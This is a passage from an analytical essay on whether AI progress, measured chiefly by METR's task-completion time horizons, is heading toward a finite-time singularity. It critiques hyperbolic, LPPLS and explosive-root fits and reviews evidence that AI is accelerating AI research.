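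The best of the eleven fits also has an ω of 5.00, which is the lowest value the procedure allowed and below Filimonov and Sornette's limit of 6. The gold forecast had the same weakness, with ω at the upper limit. Grobys took the stationary residuals as evidence that the pattern was not due to chance, but the later bootstrap study described in the previous section undermined that test.

Grobys cites the Dow's rise from 9,881 in February 2009 to 32,961 in December 2019 as a sign of continuing acceleration, and puts the growth at more than 20% a year. The compound growth rate is about 12% a year, measured from the low point of a financial crisis.

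### Why the difference comes late

Suppose a quantity follows the curve 1/(t_c − t), scaled to start at 1, and t_c is 100 years away. The last column shows an exponential that has the same values in years 0 and 50.

| Years elapsed | Growth rate of hyperbola | Hyperbola | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 1.3% | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| 50 | 2.0% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 75 | 4.0% | 4.00 | 2.83 |
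| 90 | 10% | 10.0 | 3.48 |
| 99 | 100% | 100 | 3.94 |

In the first half of the remaining time, the growth rate doubles and the two curves never differ by more than about 6%, which is less than the 7% scatter of the population data around the doomsday equation. In the second half, the gap grows to 41% by year 75, and by year 90 one curve is almost three times the other. The 6% does not depend on the time scale, so it also applies to a hyperbola fitted to a few years of AI data.

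A record that covers several halvings of the time left until t_c is much more informative about the past. Between year 0 and 1958 that time fell from 2,027 years to 69, nearly five halvings, and the growth rate on the curve rose 29-fold. No single exponential could match that rise, so von Foerster's group had good evidence that growth had been superexponential.

The date also required the link between population and growth to last for the remaining 69 years. Fitting the data could not test this assumption, however many centuries the data covered, because a curve that follows the hyperbola until 1963 and then bends away fits the data up to 1958 exactly as well as one that goes to infinity in 2026.

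## METR's time horizons, 2025–2026: singularity curves fitted to AI progress

In 2025, soon after METR published its measurements of OpenAI's GPT-5, a contributor to the forum LessWrong fitted singular curves to the time horizons. One of the curves reached infinity on 15 November 2026, two days after von Foerster's singularity date. Both dates passed, and by METR's figures that month, the best models could complete tasks of about one working week. Other people have since fitted accelerating curves to AI progress. How far any of these curves can be trusted depends first on how precisely METR measures the horizon.

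### From task times to a horizon

METR pays software engineers and specialists in machine learning and cybersecurity to complete a set of tasks. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of each task, and where nobody has completed a task, researchers estimate its length. An AI model then attempts every task several times, and METR scores each attempt as a success or a failure. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the 50% horizon is the task length at which a fitted logistic curve crosses 50%. In the version that METR set out in a March 2026 analysis of its errors, the chance of success is equivalent to

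p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with h of two hours and β of 1 should succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. If β is 0.5 and h is still two hours, the model's 80% horizon drops from 30 minutes to 7.5 minutes.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI works on them. The AI is usually several times faster than a person. Its chance of success also varies between tasks near the horizon, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

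### Seven months, four months, 3.6 months

METR first estimated in March 2025 that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR added that progress might have sped up in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months, but *METR Time Horizons* points out that only six data points supported this.

METR has changed the task suite twice since then. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so those tasks could not measure much stronger models. Time Horizon 1.1, released in January 2026, removed some flawed tasks and, by the count in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, raised the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR (2026) re-estimated time horizons for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would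 have needed large changes to the software that lets a model use tools.

The second change came in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and the trend remains exponential, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) gives the new doubling time as 3.6 months and names GPT-6 Astra among the models that can finish a week-long task.

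| Published | Task suite | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | original | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026 | Time Horizon 1.1 | about 4 months | 8- to 10-fold |
| November 2026 | extended again | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

This table is weak evidence of superexponential growth, even though the doubling times fall. The seven-month figure averages over the slower years from 2019, while the later figures come from newer models and different tasks. The last drop, from 4 months to 3.6, would leave the horizon only 21% higher after ten months, and METR cannot measure any single model that precisely.

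### Errors that grow near the frontier

Time Horizon 1.1 has about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, with none longer than 30 hours. METR's analysis identifies the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. A few tasks can determine a model's result. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours, but its estimated horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every task between two and four hours, which lowered the whole fitted curve. *How to game the METR plot* objects that people were drawing conclusions about AI timelines from just 14 such samples.

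Time-horizon estimates for frontier models can depend heavily on which tasks are included. METR estimated a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model at the time of its analysis, but only 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. Many of them are optimisation problems, which the model is generally good at.

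Very easy tasks can also distort the result. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The estimate fell despite the added successes because a few odd failures on easy tasks had made the fitted logistic curve shallower.

Some errors affect the newest models most. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure that had raised recent horizons by up to a quarter, while tending to lower those of weak models. Errors in the estimated task lengths probably also inflate strong models' horizons most, because the longest of these noisy estimates are likely to be too long and only strong models' horizons depend on them. METR's rough correction for this would cut frontier horizons by about 30%, though anything from no cut to 60% is possible. A 30% cut equals only half a doubling, or two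 months of progress, but an error that starts near zero and grows with capability bends the trend upwards, which an analyst could mistake for acceleration.

By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A month earlier, Lee (2026) had suggested in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete.

METR's doubling time is more robust than its horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including people's failed attempts, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the line on a log chart up or down but doesn't change its slope, which sets the doubling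 time. The reanalysis could not test for one bias that might change the slope. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would seem shorter than they are relative to the easy ones.

### A hyperbola that seemed to fit

The LessWrong fit used a curve that generalises the hyperbola:

H = C/(t_c − t)^q

H is the time horizon, and C sets the scale. The exponent q is 1 for an ordinary hyperbola. The growth rate is q/(t_c − t), so a higher q can produce the same growth rate today with a later critical time t_c. The contributor fixed q at several values and estimated t_c for each.

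| Exponent q | Critical time t_c | Time from a one-month horizon to t_c | On 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November 2025 | 1 day | passed |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 | 32 days | passed |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 | 111 days | passed |
| 4 | 29 May 2027 | 225 days | still ahead |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 | 362 days | still ahead |

The contributor argued that an AI able to do month-long tasks should be within a few months of doing tasks of any length, and concluded that q could hardly be more than 3. Every critical time consistent with that limit has now passed, and horizons are still finite.

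The singular curve's error kept shrinking as q rose, up to q = 40. A curve with such a high exponent is almost an exponential, so the fit improved as the singular curve came closer to the rival it was supposed to beat. With q = 40 and the growth rate of the time, about 1.84 a year in continuous terms, t_c would be about 22 years ahead, and the growth rate would rise by only 5% in the next year.

The hyperbola had seemed to fit better than the exponential, with about a third of the squared error even at q = 1. Another contributor then read the code and found that it fitted the hyperbola to horizons in hours but the exponential to their logs. A 50% error is one hour on a two-hour horizon and one minute on a two-minute horizon. Once squared, the first error counts 3,600 times as much as the second when measured in hours, but the two count the same in logs. The exponential had therefore been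 fitted to weak and strong models equally, then compared with the hyperbola using errors in hours, which depended almost entirely on the strong models.

When both curves were fitted in hours, the exponential fit better, with a total squared error of 0.107, compared with 0.141 for the hyperbola with q = 2 (a fuller write-up gives 0.209 for the hyperbola). The exponential also fit better in logs, which are the better choice here because errors in time horizons are multiplicative. The first contributor accepted the correction and added it to the post.

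METR had compared similar curves on models released from early 2019 to March 2025 and also found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola. Neither comparison rules out milder acceleration. The second contributor found that a doubly exponential curve looked almost the same as the exponential, and that an S-shaped curve, which has more parameters, fitted slightly better than either.

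### A Tuesday in 2034

Pedersen (2026), in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, looked for a critical time shared by five measures: scores on the knowledge test MMLU, the number of tokens (pieces of text) that a dollar buys, the interval between major model releases, the share of code written by the assistant Copilot, and the number of papers that mention "emergent" behaviour in AI. The piece is openly a joke and includes a countdown clock, but it explains a real fault of singularity fits more candidly than most serious pieces do.

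Each measure had a hyperbola, k/(t_c − t) + c, with its own k and c but a shared t_c. The best-fitting t_c was always the latest date the search allowed. A hyperbola with a distant t_c is almost a straight line. Over five years of data, one with t_c a century away deviates from a straight line by little more than 1% of its rise. If straight lines fit the measures best, the search moves t_c later until it reaches the limit, so the "singularity date" is the limit the analyst set. Grobys's fits to gold and US shares similarly hit the limits on the frequency ω.

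Pedersen then fitted each measure separately. Only the count of papers fitted best at a finite t_c, so the 2034 date comes from that measure alone. Removing it moves the date back to the boundary, while removing any other measure leaves the date unchanged. After a reader found three wrong MMLU scores, Pedersen corrected them and got the same date to the millisecond. The Copilot series had two data points and the curve had two free parameters, so it fitted perfectly for every date.

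Pedersen concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate while human excitement about them accelerates. The claim about machines does not follow, because MMLU scores cannot exceed 100% and so must level off however fast models improve. Pedersen also took the log of tokens per dollar before fitting, so a straight line for that measure means exponential growth.

### Scoring curves on data they have not seen

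A curve with more parameters can always match old data more closely. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore compared eight curves by how well they predicted later data. For time horizons, the research group proceeded as follows:

1. Fit each curve to the log horizons of models released up to January 2024.
2. Measure how far its predictions miss over the following six months.
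3. Add the next model to the data and repeat until the data run out.
4. Average the errors and rank the curves.

The candidates were a single straight line, a line with one bend, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, a quadratic, an exponential and a hyperbola. An exponential fitted to log data means doubly exponential growth. Reasoning models, which appeared in 2024, work through a problem in writing before they answer.

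Epoch AI applied the procedure to three other measures: its own capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, a combination of several mathematics tests, and a measure based on the programming benchmark WeirdML. Progress on the first two, and on the time horizon, had sped up since 2023. Across these three, the pair of lines predicted best, with reasoning models starting at a higher level than other models and improving two to three times as fast. WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test had little power to detect a change.

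This kind of acceleration need not continue. Each of the two lines describes exponential growth, so on this reading the doubling time fell once and then stayed constant. However, several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, and Epoch AI says it cannot determine the growth rate precisely. The pair of lines also benefits from hindsight that a forecaster in early 2024 would have lacked, because Epoch AI chose its candidates after the split had become visible.

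A sudden change in growth rate can be hard to tell from steady acceleration. Suppose a horizon doubles every eight months for two years and then every four months for two more. A quadratic fitted to the log of the horizon at five yearly points comes within about 20% of the horizon at each point, far less than the error in a single model's estimated horizon. But two years after the last point, the quadratic predicts a horizon five times as long as continued four-month doubling would give.

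Epoch AI's hyperbola was also more extreme than the one on LessWrong. Epoch fitted it to log horizons, so the log grows like 1/(t_c − t) and the horizon grows like the exponential of that. The eight curves in the comparison did not include the milder C/(t_c − t)^q, so a poor score for Epoch's hyperbola would not have ruled out the milder curve.

### Four shapes for the same record

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyzes the individual task results with a single statistical model, whereas METR first estimates each AI model's horizon and then fits a line through the horizons. The reanalysis uses a method from educational testing to estimate an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each task. Difficulty rises with the time people need, but two tasks of equal length can differ in difficulty. The ability of AI models follows one of four curves over time.

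The four curves scored almost equally well at predicting left-out results. Their forecasts were years apart.

| Shape of ability over time | One-month horizon, average forecast (95% interval) | 125-year horizon, average forecast (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, an exponential in the horizon | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
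| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

These are Bayesian fits, which start from a range of plausible parameter values (the prior) and use the data to narrow it. The reanalysis also tried a curve with a finite-time singularity, but the estimate of the critical time hardly moved from its prior, so any date it produced would have reflected the analyst's assumptions. Pedersen ran into the same problem at the edge of the search range, but it is easier to see here because the Bayesian method shows how much the data contributed.

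The data did constrain the curve's shape somewhat. The power law allowed growth slower or faster than exponential, and the fit excluded slower growth. When the reanalysis added older models, the record showed a kink that no single smooth curve fit well, which agrees with Epoch AI's two lines. The intervals in the table should be wider, because the method treats human completion times as exact.

The reanalysis also claims that METR overstates 80% horizons about tenfold, which was disputed. For one recent model, METR's estimate was 42 minutes, while the reanalysis gave about 110 minutes for tasks of typical difficulty and 5 minutes for tasks drawn at random. A statistician who works with METR reported that a similar Bayesian model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The dispute matters less for the trend, because dividing every horizon by ten would delay the forecasts by about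 a year or two without changing their shape.

### Would the LPPLS model do better?

Nobody in these exchanges fitted oscillations. In *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, Runchey proposes doing so by applying Sornette's full LPPLS formula to the log of the time horizon, because the fit would be falsifiable. Runchey argues that no observation would force anyone to give up METR's exponential, since a surprise only leads to a new doubling time. An LPPLS fit predicts a critical time, and it can fail before then if the exponent m falls outside the range from 0 to 1 or if the oscillations are missing.

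Runchey is right to ask forecasters to say in advance what would prove them wrong. Runchey also promises to drop the hypothesis in writing if a competent analyst fits the model within twelve months and finds m outside the range or no significant oscillations.

But the contrast with the exponential is exaggerated. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from one hour in March 2025, it would have reached about seven hours by November 2026. It was actually about 40 hours, so the original forecast failed. METR responded by re-estimating the doubling time, but LPPLS analysts can re-estimate t_c too, and Johansen and Sornette's singularity date for world population moved later as they added data.

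It is also unclear what should happen to AI at t_c. Runchey expects the horizon to stop being a finite, meaningful number. But with m between 0 and 1, the log horizon would stay finite at t_c, just as the log price does. An infinite horizon would need a negative exponent, as in the population fit, but Runchey's own condition rules that out. An m of 1.5, which Runchey describes as compatible with rapid growth, would mean that growth slows to a halt at t_c. A horizon can also stop being meaningful because there are too few long tasks to measure it, as happened to METR above 16 hours in May 2026. Under a loose definition of success, this measurement limit would count as the predicted change of regime.

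There is no evidence yet for the oscillations. Runchey suggests that AI companies alternate between racing to release models and pausing to raise money, train and review safety, and that each cycle may be shorter than the last. The idea is testable, but Runchey offers no measurements and declines to judge the pattern by eye from a few release dates. New models also arrive one at a time, so the best horizon to date rises in irregular steps whatever the underlying process, and these can easily look like waves.

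Runchey concedes that METR's record is too short to estimate seven parameters. If the critical time were November 2028 and ω were 8, the record from 2019 to November 2026 would contain about two oscillations, spread over a few dozen models. Even the 834 daily prices of the Hang Seng were too few to pin down t_c. "Conventional significance" would not rule out a spurious fit either, because many random series passed the usual residual test in Grobys's simulations.

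### The case for a singular curve

The best reason to expect a singularity comes from the mechanism and needs no curve fitting. If AI systems do AI research, each improvement adds to the research workforce that produces the next one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published by the research organisation Forethought, traces how recent economic models turn this into hyperbolic growth. They begin with the rate at which researchers improve a technology A:

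dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−b)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and b is positive because good ideas become harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth is slower than exponential.

Now suppose A is the efficiency of AI software and AI does all the research. A fixed stock of computers C then supplies labour L = C·A, so A enters the equation twice and its exponent becomes 1 + λ − b. Growth has a finite-time singularity whenever λ exceeds b. For example, if λ is 0.6 and b is 0.4, the exponent is 1.2 and each doubling takes 87% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, infinitely many doublings fit into about 31 months.

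The model does not depend on unusually favourable assumptions. Ideas can keep getting harder to find, as long as the growing workforce more than makes up for it. The model also leaves out any gain from smarter AI, since A measures only how efficiently a system of given ability runs. A similar feedback between people and technology kept world population growing hyperbolically for centuries.

Some evidence suggests that the feedback has begun. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's internal records. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase, and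 METR saw no bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up.

This would be a second acceleration, after the one that came with reasoning models, and a single bend in the trend would not explain both. But two accelerations are not enough to determine a curve, and the lower end of the interval allows for a modest change. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The assessment is better evidence for the mechanism than for any particular equation.

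### Why the feedback loop needs time

The economic model assumes that every gain in A immediately speeds up the next one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* objects that real feedback comes in rounds. An AI has to help design a new model, and engineers have to train it, before the new model can contribute. The paper calls the length of one round the generation time.

Rounds of fixed length make a singularity impossible, however much each one achieves. Take the equation dA/dt = A², which starts at 1 and reaches infinity at time 1. If the improvements come in rounds, A increases by A² each time:

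| Rounds completed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 6 | 42 | 1,806 | about 3.3 million |

This equation produces a singularity in continuous time but not in discrete rounds. In rounds, growth is roughly doubly exponential, but every value is finite and only finitely many rounds fit before any date.

A singularity requires the rounds to shorten so fast that infinitely many fit into a finite period. Lengths that halve each time, as in Solomonoff's toy model, meet this condition, but lengths of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on do not, because their sum grows without limit. If the condition holds, even adding the same amount to A each round produces a singularity.

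Suppose the first round takes six months, each later round is 10% shorter, and every round doubles A. Infinitely many rounds would then fit into 60 months. But training runs, experiments and chip production all take some minimum time. If no round can be shorter than one month, round length reaches that minimum after 17 rounds, in month 50, and A then doubles every month. This exponential growth is six times as fast as at the start and continues until some other limit stops it. Up to month 50, the data are identical to those of a process with no minimum, in which A would reach infinity in month 60.

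This objection is stronger than the usual remark that nothing real becomes infinite, because it identifies a quantity that companies could measure and that could stop the acceleration well before AI reaches any ceiling on ability. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proposes that frontier laboratories report their generation times. Defenders of the singular curve can point to very short loops, such as an AI rewriting the software around it in seconds, but the paper argues that these loops cover only a small part of what makes a better AI, so their gains should soon run out unless the slower parts speed up too. That seems likely, but nobody has yet measured how much the slower parts can speed up.

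None of this rules out very fast progress. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up then stopped growing, a decade of progress at the old pace would take a year. The curve would have the same shape as before, compressed in time.

The time horizon is a poor measure for detecting a singularity of this kind. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* compares it to a machine's mean time between failures, which goes to infinity when reliability reaches 100%, although nothing else about the machine has become infinite. An infinite horizon would likewise mean perfect reliability, at any length, on the kinds of tasks METR tests, which mostly have checkable answers. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

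The estimated horizon h could become infinite simply because a model succeeded on every attempt at every task. Raising h would then always improve the logistic fit, so no finite value would be best. METR's November suite delays this by adding longer tasks, but people need weeks to complete such tasks, so each new one takes longer to calibrate than the tasks it replaces.

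## An explosive-root test on AI time horizons: a worked example

Nobody appears to have published an explosive-root test on AI capability data. Wang and Chen propose the SADF and GSADF tests for AI, but only for share prices. The nearest published tests on capabilities check whether a straight-line trend bends. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems judge research experiments, fits one line to the log of its main measure before a given date and another after it. It picks 11 December 2025, the date at which two lines improve the fit most over a single line. Each line needs only three models, so one of them may be fitted to just one more observation than the two needed to define a line.

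Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one capability index for 179 models. Their procedure for detecting accelerations found that growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year in April 2024, just under the doubling they had set as their threshold.

The numbers in this example of an explosive-root test are new, approximate calculations for illustration, not published estimates. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models, so the example also has 26. Suppose the models are evenly spaced along the path from GPT-4, with a horizon of 4 minutes in March 2023, to Claude Opus 4.6, with 12 hours in February 2026. The horizon grows 180-fold, or 7.5 doublings, so its base-2 log rises by an average of 0.3 per model. Suppose also that the random steps around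 this average have a standard deviation of 0.3. The null hypothesis is that this steady exponential growth continues, and the alternative is that the log has an explosive root.

### The drift problem

Drift and accumulated random steps were of similar size in the Nasdaq record, but in this example drift adds 7.5 to the log and the random steps add only about 1.5.

With strong drift, the lagged level is almost a straight line in time, so the regression effectively tests whether growth per model rises over time. The economist Kenneth West showed in 1988 that the statistic then roughly follows a standard normal distribution in large samples. The usual 5% critical value for a single test is −0.08, which a standard normal variable exceeds about 53% of the time, so the usual test would reject a perfectly steady exponential about half the time.

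In a short record, the downward bias of least squares slightly reduces the problem. The average statistic is roughly −(σ/μ)·√(3/n), where μ is the drift, σ the standard deviation of the random steps and n the number of steps. Here the average is −0.35, and the false positive rate is about 40% instead of the intended 5%.

Skrobotov reports advice from a 2014 study by Phillips, Shi and Yu to use critical values for both weak and strong drift. For a single test with strong drift, the 5% critical value is about 1.645. But if drift is weak, even the 1% critical value is only 0.60, so a test that required 1.645 would miss many real explosive episodes.

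Another remedy is to add a straight-line trend to the regression, which makes the critical value independent of the drift, but the trend can absorb the acceleration. If the log horizon rises by 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25, the trend explains every step exactly and the estimated root is 1. An analyst could instead simulate steady exponentials with the drift estimated from the data. This works only if the estimate comes from a period without acceleration, and nobody knows in advance which period that is.

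Correcting for drift leaves the test with little power. If growth rose from 0.2 to 0.4 doublings per model halfway through the record, a single test on all 26 models, with a critical value of 1.645, would detect the change in just over a quarter of such records.

### Nine models at a time

For 26 observations, the minimum-window rule sets the smallest window at 0.36 of the sample, or about nine models. The SADF test then has 18 windows and the GSADF test has 171. The smallest window contains eight changes, and the regression estimates a constant and a root from them, which leaves six degrees of freedom. Including one past change in the regression would leave four. In the example, nine models span about eleven months, so a speed-up would have to last about that long to fill even the smallest window.

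Restricting the data to record-setting models makes the sample even smaller. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) uses 15 state-of-the-art models from METR's original study to argue for an S-shaped curve. With 15 models, the smallest window would have seven. METR had reported an R² of 0.98 for its exponential, meaning that the line explained 98% of the variation in the logs. An R² that high doesn't rule out a change in the growth rate, because a straight line also has an R² of 0.97 on the path above whose growth rate doubles halfway.

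Even ideal data might give a late answer. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, model AI progress as a sequence of improvements that each multiply capability by the same factor. They compare a constant rate of improvements with one that rises after each improvement. An observer who sees every improvement, and knows both the starting rate and the possible increase, needs about

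n = (12z²)^(1/3)·ℓ^(−2/3)

improvements to tell the two apart. Here ℓ is the increase in the log of the rate after each improvement, and z is 1.645 for a 5% error level. Li and colleagues illustrate their model with a starting doubling time of 4.5 months and a rate proportional to capability to the power 0.39. The table applies their formula to those values. It is only a rough guide in the last row, because the formula is meant for small ℓ.

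| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time to observe them | Average time to the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 129 | 6.6 months | 16.7 months |
| 10% | about 29 | 11.2 months | 17.0 months |
| 100% | about 8 | 16.8 months | 19.0 months |

When progress comes in large, infrequent steps, an observer can confirm the acceleration only shortly before the singularity. Outside observers see model releases and published papers, not individual improvements, and they don't know the rates in advance. Li and colleagues offer their dates as illustrations, not forecasts. They also find that the relative uncertainty about the time left does not shrink as the singularity approaches, much as Brée and colleagues found for single LPPLS forecasts.

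### Gaps, records and new tasks

An ADF regression treats observations as equally spaced in time, but AI companies release models irregularly. Suppose the horizon doubles every four months and the gaps between releases are 4, 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 months. Growth per release falls, and the estimated root is 0.74. If the gaps occur in the reverse order, the root is 1.34. The growth rate per month is the same in both cases, so the analyst needs a calendar-time model or regular measurements.

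Using the best horizon to date at the end of each month solves the spacing problem, but the resulting series can never fall. In simulated series with the example's drift and noise, about one step in six is a fall. Models whose horizons are measured too high are also more likely to set records. The critical values therefore have to come from simulations that use the best value to date in the same way.

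METR's record has gaps too. As of May 2026, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a published horizon. METR prioritizes evaluations that bear on the risks of autonomous AI, so the missing models aren't a random sample.

Measurement error can hide acceleration or imitate it. Independent errors make a high measurement likely to precede a lower one, which lowers the estimated root. But if the random steps were three times as large for the last five models as for the rest, the false positive rate would roughly double. Changing volatility causes the same problem for AI shares, and the problem is likely here because METR's measurements became less reliable near the limits of its tasks.

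The length of a task is an imperfect guide to how hard AI models find it. Nguyen and Fithian estimate that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If ability rose steadily, the horizon would grow unusually fast between 2 and 30 minutes and then slow down. An explosive-root test could date the fast period as an episode of acceleration. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, but their result shows why a finding of acceleration should not depend on a single scale.

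A new task suite can also create a jump in the record, and the one that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November 2026 could do so. If growth is a steady exponential without noise, a jump at the newest model gives an ADF statistic of exactly √3, or about 1.73, regardless of the jump's size or the window's length. This is above the critical value of 1.645, so a single test would reject steady growth. With a drift of 0.3 and a jump of 1.5 doublings, one more ordinary release lowers the statistic for a nine-model window to about 0.5. An explosive signal that appears with a new suite and disappears at the next release would therefore be suspect.

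### Which kind of acceleration?

Real progress can jump as well. It can also switch once to a faster exponential or keep accelerating, and these possibilities lead to very different forecasts. The table gives the approximate average ADF statistic for each, using random steps with a standard deviation of 0.3. A single record would typically differ from the average for its case by about 1.

| Path of the log horizon | Average ADF statistic |
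|---|---|
| Steady exponential, 0.3 doublings per model | −0.3 |
| A jump of 1.5 doublings at the newest model | 0.8 |
| The same jump, five models later | 0.2 |
| Growth doubles halfway, from 0.2 to 0.4, and stays there | 1.0 |
| Growth rises by 5% with every model (a root of 1.05) | 1.4 |
| Growth rises from 0.2 to 0.5 for eight models, tested at the end of this surge | 1.4 |
| The same surge, five models after growth has returned to 0.2 | 0.3 |

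None of the averages reaches 1.645, so the test would usually miss even the continuing acceleration. A rejection would not distinguish between the lasting speed-up, the continuing acceleration and the temporary surge.

More precise data would improve the test's power but would not solve the second problem. If the random steps had a standard deviation of 0.1, the average statistic would be 3.6 for the lasting speed-up, 5.1 for the continuing acceleration and 4.3 at the end of the surge. The test would nearly always reject in all three cases, although only one has a lasting explosive root.

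A second test on only the data after the bend could help distinguish a faster exponential, which has a root of 1 there, from continuing acceleration, which has a root above 1. Skrobotov reports that Sollis discussed a related remedy that first estimates the date of the break in drift. But with twelve models after the bend, the second test's statistic would average only about 2 under continuing acceleration, even with the smaller random steps.

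In Chen and colleagues' simulations, explosive prices caused by a foreseen technology were false positives because the test was meant to detect a bubble. A capability test is meant to detect acceleration itself. But the extra growth in those simulations rose and then faded, and the rapid growth of time horizons may also fade. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that horizons would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts) took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. A test run during such a surge could correctly detect acceleration without giving any reason to expect a singularity.

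The combined growth rate of several companies can rise even when none of them is accelerating. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share increased, growth in the total rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in 2026. The growth rate of the sum of two steady exponentials rises until the faster one makes up nearly all of the total.

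The trend in frontier AI capability can bend for a similar reason. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, nostalgebraist (2024) argued in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had each sped up only once. OpenAI's growth on Epoch AI's capability index roughly doubled in 2024, with the arrival of reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. If Anthropic's change came from the same advance arriving later, the frontier did not accelerate twice for independent reasons. This weakens the case for continuing acceleration, although the two changes could still have different causes.

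### What METR found at Anthropic

METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of improving its models had roughly doubled, but it did not use an explosive-root test. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

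The main published evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. METR found that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An index of this kind behaves more like the log of the time horizon than like the horizon itself. Ho and colleagues found that the log of the horizon rises roughly in a straight line with their own index. On their conversion, index growth of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by 7.6 each year, and twice that growth multiplies it by 58. A steeper straight line on the index therefore means faster exponential growth in the time horizon, but doesn't by itself mean continuing acceleration.

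The interval also understates the uncertainty, because it reflects only one way of analysing the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across other analyses and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR suggests two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

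Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump at Claude Mythos and no change in slope afterwards, but that the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with both a jump and a change of slope. The slope after Mythos was then 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the change began ten weeks later. The error bars are wide enough that dprkay also considers noise a possible explanation. A real speed-up is still likely, but its size depends on how much of the rise the analyst attributes to the jump.

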